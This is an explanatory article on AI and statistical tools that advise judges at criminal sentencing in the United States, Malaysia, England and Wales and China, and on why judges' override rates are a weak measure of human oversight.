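# AI recommendations in criminal sentencing: how often judges override them, and what override rates show about human oversight

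## What a sentencing judge decides and where an algorithm's advice comes in

At sentencing, a court sets the penalty for someone it has convicted. In some courts, the judge now has computed advice as well as the case file and the lawyers' arguments, such as a suggested penalty or a score for how likely the offender is to commit another crime. A risk assessment tool is a formula or model that uses facts about a person to estimate their chance of reoffending or missing court. Most of the research comes from the United States, where Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used these tools at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did.

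The judge can nearly always ignore the algorithm's advice. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out that American states have made these recommendations advisory. People who defend the tools argue that bad advice need not lead to a bad sentence, because the judge still decides. That argument depends on how willing judges are to reject bad advice. Counting how often they reject advice is not a reliable test of this, because a careful judge and a careless one can reject it equally often.

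### What the judge has to weigh

The law usually gives a sentencing judge more than one aim. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Code requires a court sentencing an adult to consider five aims, which it does not rank: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to people affected by the offence. According to the Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines that judges there use, the Sentencing Act 2026 clarified that protecting the public includes protecting victims of crime.

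A federal judge in the United States works from a similar list. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence* (2020) calls for a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to reflect the seriousness of the offence and punish it justly, deter crime, protect the public from further crimes by the defendant, and provide any training or treatment the defendant needs. The judge must also consider factors such as the defendant's history, the range in the sentencing guidelines and restitution to victims. A risk assessment tool bears directly on only one item on these lists, protection from further crimes by the defendant.

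People have long disagreed about what punishment is for. On a retributive view, offenders should get the punishment they deserve for what they have done, regardless of how likely they are to offend again. On a utilitarian view, punishment is justified by the crime it prevents, so the chance of reoffending matters a great deal. Many legal scholars want to combine the two. The most influential compromise is Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism", which *Assessing Risk* identifies as the theory on which the use of risk assessment at sentencing has generally been based. Under this theory, what the offender deserves sets the maximum penalty, and the judge may take risk into account below it. A judge who holds this view would follow a high risk score only up to that maximum, however accurate the score.

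The aims of sentencing can also conflict for the same person. Young offenders reoffend more, so age carries a large weight in almost every risk assessment tool, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, which began using risk assessment in the early 2000s, and found that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. The journal version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) describes judges' departures from the recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the tool recommends may still fully accept its estimate of the risk.

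The judge does not always set the sentence alone. Stevenson and Doleac report that in Virginia, trials before a judge accounted for about 10% of felony convictions and jury trials for about 2%. The rest came from guilty pleas, and in some of those the prosecution and the defence had already agreed on a sentence, which the judge only had to approve. The lawyers could see the risk assessment while they bargained, so a gap between the tool's recommendation and the final sentence may result from the prosecutor's decisions as much as the judge's.

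### Why like cases end differently

Neither statute specifies how much each aim should count. Given the same file, a judge who cares most about deterrence may choose prison and one who hopes for rehabilitation may choose probation, and both will have followed the law.

Decisions can also differ for less respectable reasons. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Bureau of Justice Assistance digest of a study of bail in New York City, says that things beyond the facts of the case, such as the defendant's demeanour, may sway a judge. It adds that such influences make it hard to know how consistent decisions are between courtrooms, or even between defendants before the same judge. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites asylum and immigration cases in which judges differed enormously even though cases were assigned at random.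 Random assignment should give no judge a systematically harder set of cases, so most of a difference that large must come from the judges.

US federal law directs judges to avoid "unwarranted sentence disparities" between defendants with similar records and similar conduct. The main official reason for adopting risk assessment tools is that a formula always gives the same output for the same inputs. Stevenson and Doleac attribute the tools' rapid spread in American sentencing to a desire for more efficient and consistent sentences. In a policy brief a year earlier (2018), they described the hope that the tools would standardise decisions.

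In Virginia, the stated aim was instead to free up prison beds, which the state needed after its legislature abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. The legislature set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and the risk assessment tool was used to choose them.

The promise of consistency is also in tension with the promise that the judge decides, because sentences become uniform only if judges follow the tool, and human control requires them to be ready to depart from it. *Assessing Risk* found that judges within Virginia followed the same recommendation at very different rates, which reintroduces disparity.

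### Bail, sentence and parole

Officials use risk assessment at several points in a criminal case, and people arguing about "algorithms in court" often confuse them. The first is the pretrial decision, when the charge has not yet been proved and a judge releases the defendant, detains the defendant, or sets bail or other conditions. The Justice Department's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* explains that under US federal law, the judge must release the defendant on a promise to appear or an unsecured bond, unless that would not "reasonably assure" the defendant's appearance in court or would endanger someone.

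Sentencing follows conviction. Parole comes later, when a board considers whether to release a prisoner before the sentence ends. The rules vary by country and by sentence. According to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *New Changes to the Sentencing Act and the Implications for Children*, offenders in England and Wales serving one type of sentence must complete two-thirds of the custodial term before the Parole Board can release them. Until recently, that type of sentence was limited mainly to terrorism offences. Where a legislature abolishes parole, as Virginia's did, the sentencing judge's decision determines more of the time a person serves.

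Much of the best evidence on judges and algorithms concerns bail, because bail decisions are easier to evaluate than sentences. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017) describes the legal objective of American bail judges as narrow and measurable, which is to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct before trial. The objectives of sentencing, such as balancing retribution and mercy, are hard to measure. If a bail judge releases a defendant whom the tool rated high risk, a researcher can check whether that defendant came to court. The same person's later conduct would be weaker evidence about a sentencing judge's decision to spare them prison, because the judge may have been considering blame rather than predicting behavior. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the term "omitted payoff problem" for decisions that serve aims the researcher's measure leaves out.

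Bail studies can therefore inform sentencing only in part. They can show whether officials with real power over defendants notice a score, defer to a recommendation, or lose interest in it after a year or two. But sentencing judges may depart from advice about risk for reasons that bail law mostly excludes, so bail figures don't describe sentencing or show how often a sentencing judge should depart. The difference isn't complete, since Stevenson and Doleac expect a reluctance to jail teenagers to affect bail decisions too, even where prevention is supposedly the only ground for detention.

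### What the tool gives the judge

The advice can be a numerical risk score. With most current tools, someone calculates the score by adding up points on what Stevenson and Doleac call a "weighted checklist", which assigns points for factors such as age and earlier convictions. In most jurisdictions the score only ranks defendants against one another and doesn't give a probability of reoffending. Cut-offs then sort the scores into classes such as low, moderate and high risk. Where to put a cut-off is a policy choice. Virginia's sentencing commission set its first cut-off to pick out the lowest-risk quarter of eligible nonviolent offenders because the legislature had asked for a quarter.

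A risk score becomes a recommendation only when someone attaches an action to it. A recommended disposition is a type of outcome, such as release, probation or prison. On Virginia's form for nonviolent offenders, the recommendation is a checkbox labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", directly below the sentence that the guidelines recommend. The score behind it is on a different page.

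*Who decides?*, an article by the economist Alex Albright for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, distinguishes between an algorithm's prediction and a recommendation based on it, which maps the prediction to an action. Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases in which they did not, and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common in borderline cases, independently of the prediction. This may be partly because following the recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime.

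An algorithm can also recommend a sentence length, as a number of months or a range. A sentence recommendation tool is software that suggests a penalty based on past sentences in similar cases. It summarizes for the judge what other judges have done, and can do so without predicting what the offender will do. Risk scores can affect the recommended length too. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders raises the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300% as the score passes successive cut-offs.

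Some legal scholars object to this use. *Punishing Risk* (2018) argues that the creators of actuarial risk tools, which are based on statistics about past offenders, explicitly warned that they had not designed them to determine the length of a sentence. This objection is weaker for Virginia's tool, which a sentencing commission built for that purpose. Where the objection does apply, a judge who refuses to let the score determine the length of a sentence is acting consistently with the creators' warning.

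The term "AI" fits most of these tools only loosely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk assessment tools now in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a program fits many versions of a formula to data and keeps the one with the smallest error. For example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool common in US courts, assigns whole-number weights to nine factors. They could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simpler tools may be almost as accurate. Stevenson and Doleac cite a study of missed court dates in which a rule based on age and earlier failures to appear did nearly as well as models with all 64 available variables.

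All of these tools make many mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that tools used at sentencing scored between 0.57 and 0.75 in the larger validation studies, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge who sees enough cases will get bad advice, whether it comes from a paper checklist or a trained model, and both raise the same question of oversight.

### What the judge does with it

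In a hypothetical case, a judge is sentencing a 22-year-old man for his third burglary. After reading the file, she has six months in prison in mind. She then looks at the tool's output, which classifies him as high-risk and recommends twelve months.

A judge overrides the tool when her final decision differs from its recommendation, whether her decision is harsher or more lenient. If the tool recommends twelve months in prison, both eighteen months and probation are overrides. The override rate is the share of cases with a recommendation in which the judge overrides it. This rate depends on what the tool recommends as well as on the judge. A six-month prison sentence would override a recommendation of twelve months, but it would follow a recommendation that said only "prison".

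Suppose the judge imposes the twelve months the tool recommended. She may have gone back to the file and concluded that a third burglary deserves that sentence, or she may have deferred to the tool, adopting its figure without judging the case independently. The court record will show the same sentence in both cases.

One reason judges may defer to an algorithm is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and neglect other information. Suppose the official who filled in the worksheet attributed a brother's conviction to the defendant, and a letter in the file shows the error. A judge affected by automation bias doesn't read the letter, or reads it and trusts the printout anyway.

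Anchoring is harder to spot. A number someone has already seen pulls their later numerical judgment toward it, even if they settle on a different number. The judge had six months in mind, saw the tool recommend twelve, and settled on nine. By the definition above she overrode the tool, but its recommendation still added three months to the man's sentence. Professional training does not reliably prevent anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list it among the biases that experiments have found in professional magistrates as well as in jurors.

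This makes even a high override rate hard to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note frequent overrides in several major US studies and see no evidence that judges rely too much on the tools, but the judge who settled on nine months would be counted as independent in any such tally. A low rate is even harder to interpret, because it could come from judges who checked every recommendation and found it sound, judges who would have given the same sentences without the tool, or judges who stopped checking long ago.

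## How the tools in use produce their advice, country by country

How easily a judge can check a tool's advice depends on the kind of advice it gives. Malaysian magistrates get a suggested sentence from software trained on past cases. Judges in the United States and in England and Wales more often get an estimate of the offender's risk. Two Californian courts are testing a program that drafts legal text. The table lists the main tools.

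| Tool | What goes in | What the judge gets | Use and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Sentencing System, Malaysia (courts of Sabah and Sarawak, with a state-owned firm) | Personal details, criminal record, weight of drugs | A suggested sentence or range | Drug possession and, at first, rape. In use in Sabah and Sarawak; under study for the rest of the country in December 2025 |
| COMPAS, United States (Equivant, a private company) | Fixed and changeable facts about the offender | Risk scores | Sentencing in several states; in use in March 2026 |
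| Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders, United States (state sentencing commission) | Points for facts about the offender | A checkbox recommending alternative punishment | Eligible nonviolent offenders; dates from the early 2000s |
| OASys, England and Wales (prison and probation services) | A probation officer's assessment of risk factors | A probation officer's report | Replacement due during 2026 |
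| 206 System, Shanghai, China | Past cases and legal codes | Help with evidence and the severity of the sentence | Known here from a brief secondary account |
| Learned Hand, California, United States (private company) | Court documents | Draft orders and research memos | Mainly civil cases; the contract plans tests in criminal cases |

### Malaysia

Malaysia is the clearest example of courts using software to suggest the sentence itself. The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, developed the AI Sentencing System (also called AiCOS) with Sarawak Information Systems, a firm owned by the Sarawak state government. According to *Malaysia* (2026), a country profile from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the developers built it on records in the courts' electronic case management system. A magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah,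 first used it in February 2020, in drug cases.

For the law dissertation *Seeing Eye to AI*, Mohd Nizam (2021) interviewed the courts' AI committee about the project. Collecting the data, training the model, consulting court users and putting the system into operation took about six months. For drug possession, the committee chose the factors that lawyers plead most often as inputs. The model therefore omits circumstances that lawyers seldom raise, and the courts allow judges to depart from the recommendation when such a circumstance matters.

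In Malaysia, the magistrate types in details of the offender and the offence. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Criminal Sentencing in Malaysia* (Mohd Shith Putera, Saripan and colleagues, 2022) lists these as age, citizenship, occupation, marital status, the weight of the drugs and whether this is a first offence. The software then applies patterns found in cases from Sabah and Sarawak between 2014 and 2019 and displays a recommended sentence.

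In *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, Liew reports that the Chief Judge of the two states gave a different list of inputs, which adds gender and "past acquittals" and leaves out the weight of the drugs. "Acquittals" may be a mistake for "convictions". If it is accurate, the system takes account of charges that a court has already rejected, and the magistrate and the defence would want to know whether those charges count for or against the defendant.

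The developers removed race from the model to reduce the risk of bias, but nationality appears in every published list of inputs. Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) quotes a 2020 report in which the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, described such measures as valuable but imperfect and five years of data as "somewhat limited". Removing a variable also leaves in any others that correlate with it. In an American example from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, risk assessment tools do not use race, but a formula that treats youth as a risk affects Black defendants more because they tend to be younger than white defendants. Occupation or nationality could have a similar effect in Malaysia.

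Outsiders could not easily test for it, because the model was confidential when Mohd Nizam interviewed the committee in August 2021. The judiciary planned to own the model eventually, so that defendants could see how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, Khong and Ho (2022) had to hypothesize about its components from what one judgment disclosed. They describe two standard methods. Linear regression adds up weighted facts to predict a number. For example, an invented formula for drug possession might start at six months, add three for an earlier conviction and add one for every 0.1 grams, so a repeat offender caught with 0.1 grams would get ten months. Logistic regression predicts the probability of an outcome, such as prison rather than a fine.

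The Sun mentions a Sabah drug case in which the system recommended ten months' imprisonment with a probability of 54%. That figure could be the chance that courts would imprison such an offender at all, which would make prison only slightly more likely than not. It could also be the chance of a sentence of about ten months, which would be a fairly confident prediction given how many other lengths were possible. A magistrate should treat those two results quite differently. On either reading, the percentage describes what courts had done with similar offenders and doesn't show whether they were right.

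The system can also suggest a range. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, it proposed a fine of RM800 to RM1,000. Mohd Nizam describes a way to compute ranges that the legal scholar Vincent Chiao proposed for sentencing software in general. The software finds the average sentence in similar cases and shows the judge the sentences within one standard deviation (a measure of how widely sentences spread around the average). If similar offenders got ten months on average, with a standard deviation of two months, the judge would see eight to twelve months. The Malaysian system may calculate its ranges differently, but a wider range means fewer overrides because more sentences fall inside it.

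Mohd Nizam would call such a system accurate if its predictions resemble the sentences human judges give. By that standard, a tool can be perfectly accurate while repeating years of overly harsh sentences. Chiao proposes letting the software learn from judges' departures from its recommendations, so that its predictions keep up with judicial opinion. But this works only if judges depart when they disagree. If they defer, each new sentence enters the data as further support for the old recommendation.

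The Chief Judge told Liew that reading the past decisions lawyers submit takes at least an hour, whereas the software processes them and recommends a sentence in a few minutes. But a magistrate saves that time only if she doesn't read the decisions herself, and she would need to read them to check the recommendation.

The system covers fewer offences than some descriptions suggest. It initially handled drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act 1952 and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). The courts chose these offences because they had a lot of data on them. In August 2021, however, the AI committee told Mohd Nizam that the system was available only for drug possession. The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022) also mentions only drug possession, but Mohd Shith Putera and colleagues (2022) still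 list both offences.

Courts in Peninsular Malaysia began a much broader trial on 23 July 2021. According to The Vibes' *Artificial intelligence in M'sian courts sends shivers* (2021), courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam would start with 20 offences, including assault, theft and traffic violations. A second phase from August would cover 30 offences, and a third, from January to April 2022, would add the other offences recorded in the courts' electronic system. Magistrates on the peninsula received recommendations based on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo. The Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam trials ended in April 2022, and two months later The Star still described AI sentencing on the peninsula as in the pipeline.

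Accounts of what happened next conflict. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) described a gradual introduction across the peninsula, and the Blavatnik School of Government's 2026 profile describes Malaysia's criminal justice tools as nationwide. But in December 2025 the Chief Justice said that magistrates and Sessions Court judges in Sabah and Sarawak were already using AI, while the judiciary was still exploring it for the peninsula (Malay Mail, 2025). He heads the judiciary, so his account deserves the most weight. Unless the courts expanded the system in the first half of 2026, "nationwide" is wrong for sentencing.

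### United States

Most American tools estimate risk without proposing a sentence. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026) lists three that were common at sentencing as of March 2026. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which is widely used in states including California, Wisconsin and Florida. It combines fixed facts about offenders with facts that can change. Its maker, Equivant, publishes little about how it works, and a Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged that secrecy in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to linear regression, which adds up weighted facts as the invented Malaysian formula does.

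The other two tools belong to the Level of Service family. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) dates from the 1990s and grew out of clinical psychology and criminology. Its designers used theory and earlier research to decide the form of the calculation, whereas a machine learning program would derive it from data. Besides estimating the chance of reoffending, it identifies "criminogenic needs", the changeable factors that treatment or supervision might address. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) also helps with planning that supervision. A score alone is not a recommendation, so a judge could treat a high score as a reason for more treatment or for more prison without overriding the tool.

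The PSA is a pretrial tool, but it shows how a statistical model becomes a points checklist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its designers appear to have used logistic regression to measure how much each factor raises the odds of a bad outcome, then rounded the results to whole numbers. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.

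Suppose, as an invented example with three factors, that in the regression a pending charge multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 2.9, repeated failures to appear in court by 2.2, and an earlier conviction by 1.4. Rounding gives three points, two points and one point. A defendant with only a pending charge scores three, as does one with an earlier conviction and repeated failures to appear. Their odds are also nearly the same, since 2.2 times 1.4 is about 3.1.

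Now suppose that 10% of defendants with no points are arrested again. In this model, either defendant with three points has about a 25% chance of a new arrest. Someone with all three factors scores six, the maximum, and has about a 50% chance, but a judge who sees six points out of six could easily think a new arrest almost certain. A label such as "high risk" hides the estimated chance even more.

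Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders has a checkbox that recommends an alternative to jail or prison. Researchers can compare that recommendation with the sentence, which makes Virginia much easier to study than a state where judges see only a COMPAS score. Virginia also has a separate pretrial tool with a similar name, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, and figures for one do not apply to the other.

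Pennsylvania also has two separate tools that are easy to confuse, a sentencing risk tool and a machine learning model that its parole board uses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the parole board's model is a random forest, which builds many decision trees and combines their predictions. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are under 25 and then whether they have an earlier conviction for violence.

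American judges can also get a predicted sentence from one of the parties. Federal defenders have begun to use SentencingStats, a machine learning platform that uses past federal sentences to predict the likely one. They use its figures to argue for a shorter sentence or to show that judges have been inconsistent. A prediction from the defence may anchor a judge as much as one from the court's own software, but the judge knows it is meant to help the defendant and can hear the prosecutor challenge it.

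### How accurate the risk scores are

Counting correct predictions is a poor way to judge a risk score. If fewer than 5% of the people released reoffend, a tool that rates everyone safe will be right more than 95% of the time but will identify none of the people who reoffend. The count also depends on the cut-off. A court that labels people high-risk at a 20% chance of reoffending will wrongly flag more of them than a court that uses 45%, even if the scores are identical.

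Researchers therefore often use a measure called the area under the curve (AUC), which covers every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two people who reoffended had scores of 8 and 4, and three who did not had scores of 6, 3 and 2. Pairing each person who reoffended with each person who did not gives six pairs. The person with 8 outranks all three, and the person with 4 outranks two. The tool therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, which gives it an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

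Real tools do worse than this example. The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cites three surveys of the research:

| What the survey covered | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same nine tools, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in 13 countries (an older survey): any offence | 0.66 on average |
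| The same older survey: violent offences | 0.72 on average |
| The same older survey: sexual offences | 0.74 on average |

The larger sentencing studies are more reliable, because chance affects small samples more. The lowest result, 0.42, is worse than guessing. A tool that scores 0.57 ranks the wrong person first in 43 out of 100 pairs, and one that scores 0.75 does so in 25.

These figures don't measure whether the probabilities are right. A tool that ranked everyone perfectly but gave each person twice their true chance of reoffending would still have an AUC of 1. Calibration tests this. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of reoffending will reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies publish calibration results. This matters at sentencing because being likely to reoffend can justify a different penalty from being more dangerous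 than most offenders.

The AUC also doesn't show how often a judge should override the tool. It measures how well the tool ranks people, so a value of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of recommendations are right and that a careful judge would reject the other 30%. Nor does it show which people the tool has ranked wrongly. A judge may be able to spot some of them because she has information the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention remorse and gang tattoos, which a judge may notice and a database may not contain. But judges also make errors of their own, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give fatigue as an example. An override improves on the tool's prediction only if what the judge noticed is a better guide than the score.

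### England and Wales

In England and Wales, judges receive risk scores through a probation officer, who uses the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which dates from 2002. The officer collects information on a range of risk factors, and the system applies weights to assess the person's risk. One component is a statistical formula based on national data, long known as the Offender Group Reconviction Scale and recently renamed the All Reoffending Predictor.

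*Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, states that OASys does not incorporate AI. Even so, OASys can become less accurate as patterns of offending change, because a formula fitted to earlier offenders will gradually misjudge new ones unless someone checks and corrects it. If reoffending falls, for instance, an old formula will overestimate the risk that people will reoffend.

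The probation service is due to replace OASys during 2026 with a system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). ARNS will still use actuarial data about reoffending, and it will produce plans for before and after sentencing as well as risk assessments.

A judge who relies on a probation report may be deferring to the officer, to the formula or to both. The officer may have corrected the formula's score or accepted it without much thought. An English override rate calculated like Virginia's, by comparing the score with the sentence, would therefore combine the officer's decisions with the judge's.

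Probation staff are starting to use AI in the work surrounding the score. The service's case management system now has a search function, based on a language model, that finds relevant notes even when the wording differs or a word is misspelt. Another tool, Justice Transcribe, summarized more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026. Neither tool recommends a sentence, but an officer who writes a pre-sentence report from a faulty summary could pass the error to the judge, who would see no AI recommendation to make her suspicious.

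In May 2025 the Independent Sentencing Review, a government-commissioned review of sentencing policy, proposed AI tools that would assess whether a person is suitable for a sentence in the community, which would bring software closer to the sentencing decision. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues treat this as a possible future use and describe the service's current AI as limited and mostly administrative.

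### China and the "robot judges"

*AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*, Sabra's case study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes how Shanghai's 206 System and the Hangzhou Internet Court's Xiao Zhi analyse past cases and legal codes. They help evaluate evidence, check sentencing requirements and identify how severe a sentence should be. This is a more modest role than the one described in many stories about machines replacing judges in China.

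That description is too brief to establish what a Chinese judge sees at sentencing, and the form of the advice would greatly affect oversight. If the software only finds similar cases, the judge still has to read them and work out a sentence. If it predicts a sentence, the number may anchor her before she has formed a view. A deviation alert, which warns a judge that her sentence is unusual, would come after she has made up her mind and put pressure only on judges who depart from the norm. A low override rate under such a system could mean that judges had changed their sentences to clear the warning.

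Sabra repeats a claim that China's "Smart Courts" project cut average trial times by 30%. The technologies behind that figure are speech recognition, text recognition and language processing, which courts used to produce transcripts, so the figure is not evidence that software is choosing sentences.

The 2022 Reuters article on Malaysia mentions "AI judges in Chinese courts" and robot judges deciding small claims in Estonia. Sabra found no fully autonomous system giving final court decisions in the "Global Majority", a term for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, including China. Estonia is outside that group, but Mohd Shith Putera and colleagues describe only an initiative to introduce such a system there. Small claims are also civil disputes, so a robot judge deciding them would not be sentencing anyone.

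### Drafts written by language models

The newest tools use language models, programs that generate text using patterns from a very large body of writing. Courts have begun to test them as legal assistants. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court started a pilot of a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts orders and writes research memos. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters, a news organization that obtained the court's documents, reported that judges were so far using it primarily for civil cases. Riverside County was also testing it, mostly for memos in civil and probate cases.

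The Los Angeles contract, worth roughly $314,000, includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal division. It permits use on motions to suppress, which ask the judge to exclude evidence from the trial, and on motions for post-conviction relief, which ask the court to reconsider the case of someone already convicted. These motions are not sentencing hearings, but they can determine whether a person goes to prison or stays there.

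The court told CalMatters that it was testing the tool on motions judges had already decided, and that it was months, "if not years", from putting such a tool into use. The contract also allows tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether the parties knew about the testing. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published any results.

The possible use closest to sentencing involves California's Racial Justice Act, under which people can challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. According to a judge who attended a court presentation, two senior judges said the tool could one day generate tentative decisions on these petitions. The company's founder and the court's executive officer denied any such plan. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not begun. The judge who attended the presentation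 feared that courts would treat the draft as a "reference point" and "get stuck to that initial analysis". This is anchoring, but with reasons attached to the conclusion. A judge who doubts a suggested sentence of twelve months has to justify the number herself, but a fluent draft already includes a justification, which may make the conclusion harder to question.

In June 2024, a court in Shenzhen, China, introduced a language model for civil and commercial cases. The model drafts the reasoning after the judge has reached a preliminary decision, and the judge then reviews and edits the draft. This order partly protects her decision from the model's influence, but the same system has already summarized the facts and disputed issues for her. Because the model drafts the reasons afterward, they are poor evidence of how she reached the decision. Sabra reports that the developers expected to add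 criminal functions by 2025, but this forecast does not show that judges have used them in criminal cases.

Judges' own accounts suggest that most of them check AI output. In a UNESCO survey that Sabra cites, 44% of judges had used AI tools for work, and only 6% reported using the output without verification. Because the judges were reporting on themselves, the true share who skip verification may be higher.

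Overrides of drafts are also much harder to count than overrides of recommended sentences. A judge might keep a draft's conclusion and rewrite all its reasons, or reverse the conclusion and keep most of the text, and neither is easy to classify as an override or not. A researcher would also need both the draft and the final order. Court policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who changes a few paragraphs of a draft does not have to disclose that it existed.

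## How to tell agreement from deference

An override rate alone can't show what the recommendation did to judges' decisions. For that, a researcher also has to know what they would have decided without it. Let A1 be the share of cases in which judges who see the advice match it, and let A0 be the unaided agreement, the share in which they would have matched it anyway. Then:

- Override rate = 1 − A1
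- Net effect of the advice on matching = A1 − A0

A court that publishes its override rate has published A1 in another form. Readers still don't know A0.

### Two courts with the same override rate

Take two invented courts, North and South, where judges use the same kind of tool.

| Invented example | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a recommendation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Matches without the advice | 940 | 600 |
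| Matches with the advice | 950 | 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Matches the advice added | 10 | 350 |

Judges in both North and South overrode the tool 5% of the time. North's judges would have imposed nearly all of the recommended sentences anyway, but in South the advice changed the result in at least 350 cases.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of cases in which a person followed the advice, out of those in which their own view differed from it. This separates deference from agreement because it excludes cases in which the person already agreed. South's judges initially disagreed with the recommendation in 400 cases and followed it in 350 of them (88%), while North's initially disagreed in 60 and followed it in 10 (17%).

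Those percentages assume that no judge moved away from the advice after seeing it, but some might if they distrust the tool. Suppose North's judges switched towards the recommendation in 40 cases and away from it in 30. There would still be a net gain of 10 matches, but their reliance would be 40 out of 60, or 67%. So even someone who knows A1 and A0 may badly underestimate how often the advice changed a judge's mind.

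A judge can also change her mind after seeing a recommendation without deferring to it. A judge in South might see an unexpectedly high recommendation, go back to the file and find an earlier conviction she had overlooked, which is a good use of advice. A judge in North might copy the tool's figure without opening the file. If she would have chosen the same sentence without the tool, her deference does no harm until the tool makes a mistake, and it adds nothing to A1 − A0.

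### Whether the overrides fall on the errors

Suppose a court received 1,000 recommendations from an AI system, 100 of which were wrong, and its judges overrode 50. If 45 of the overridden recommendations were wrong, the judges caught 45% of the errors. If only 5 were wrong, they caught 5%, about what they would have caught by choosing 50 cases at random.

If we also assume that judges who reject a wrong recommendation always reach the right sentence, the judges who caught 45 errors would leave 60 bad sentences, 55 from errors they missed and 5 from rejecting sound advice. The judges who caught 5 would leave 140, more than the 100 that would result from following the tool every time.

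The override rate limits how many of a tool's errors judges could have corrected. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and judges override it in 5%, they left at least half of its errors uncorrected. This calculation requires an independent measure of the tool's error rate.

A high override rate does not guarantee good oversight, since judges who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but also discard 900 sound recommendations. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticizes official guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign that no human is really deciding. Citing experimental research, he argues that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, so calls for more overrides give only the appearance of quality control. He counts as harmful the overrides by American judges who detain defendants the tool recommended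 releasing. Whether those overrides were harmful depends partly on how one weighs detention against the risk of crime, but his general point doesn't depend on that example.

People can use advice badly by following it too often or too seldom overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues give a way to measure the loss from each separately. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it more than they should have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If judges behave similarly, a chief judge who told colleagues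 to override more often would be addressing the smaller problem.

A judge who follows a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking facts with an AI assistant, accounts for this by measuring over-reliance as the difference between people's mistakes with and without the assistant's help on the items it got wrong. In the invented court, judges who caught 45 of the 100 errors still gave 55 wrong sentences. If they would have given 50 in the same cases unaided, the tool added only 5.

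### What makes a recommendation wrong

These calculations work only if someone can tell which recommendations were wrong. Sometimes that is easy, as when the worksheet lists a brother's conviction as the defendant's.

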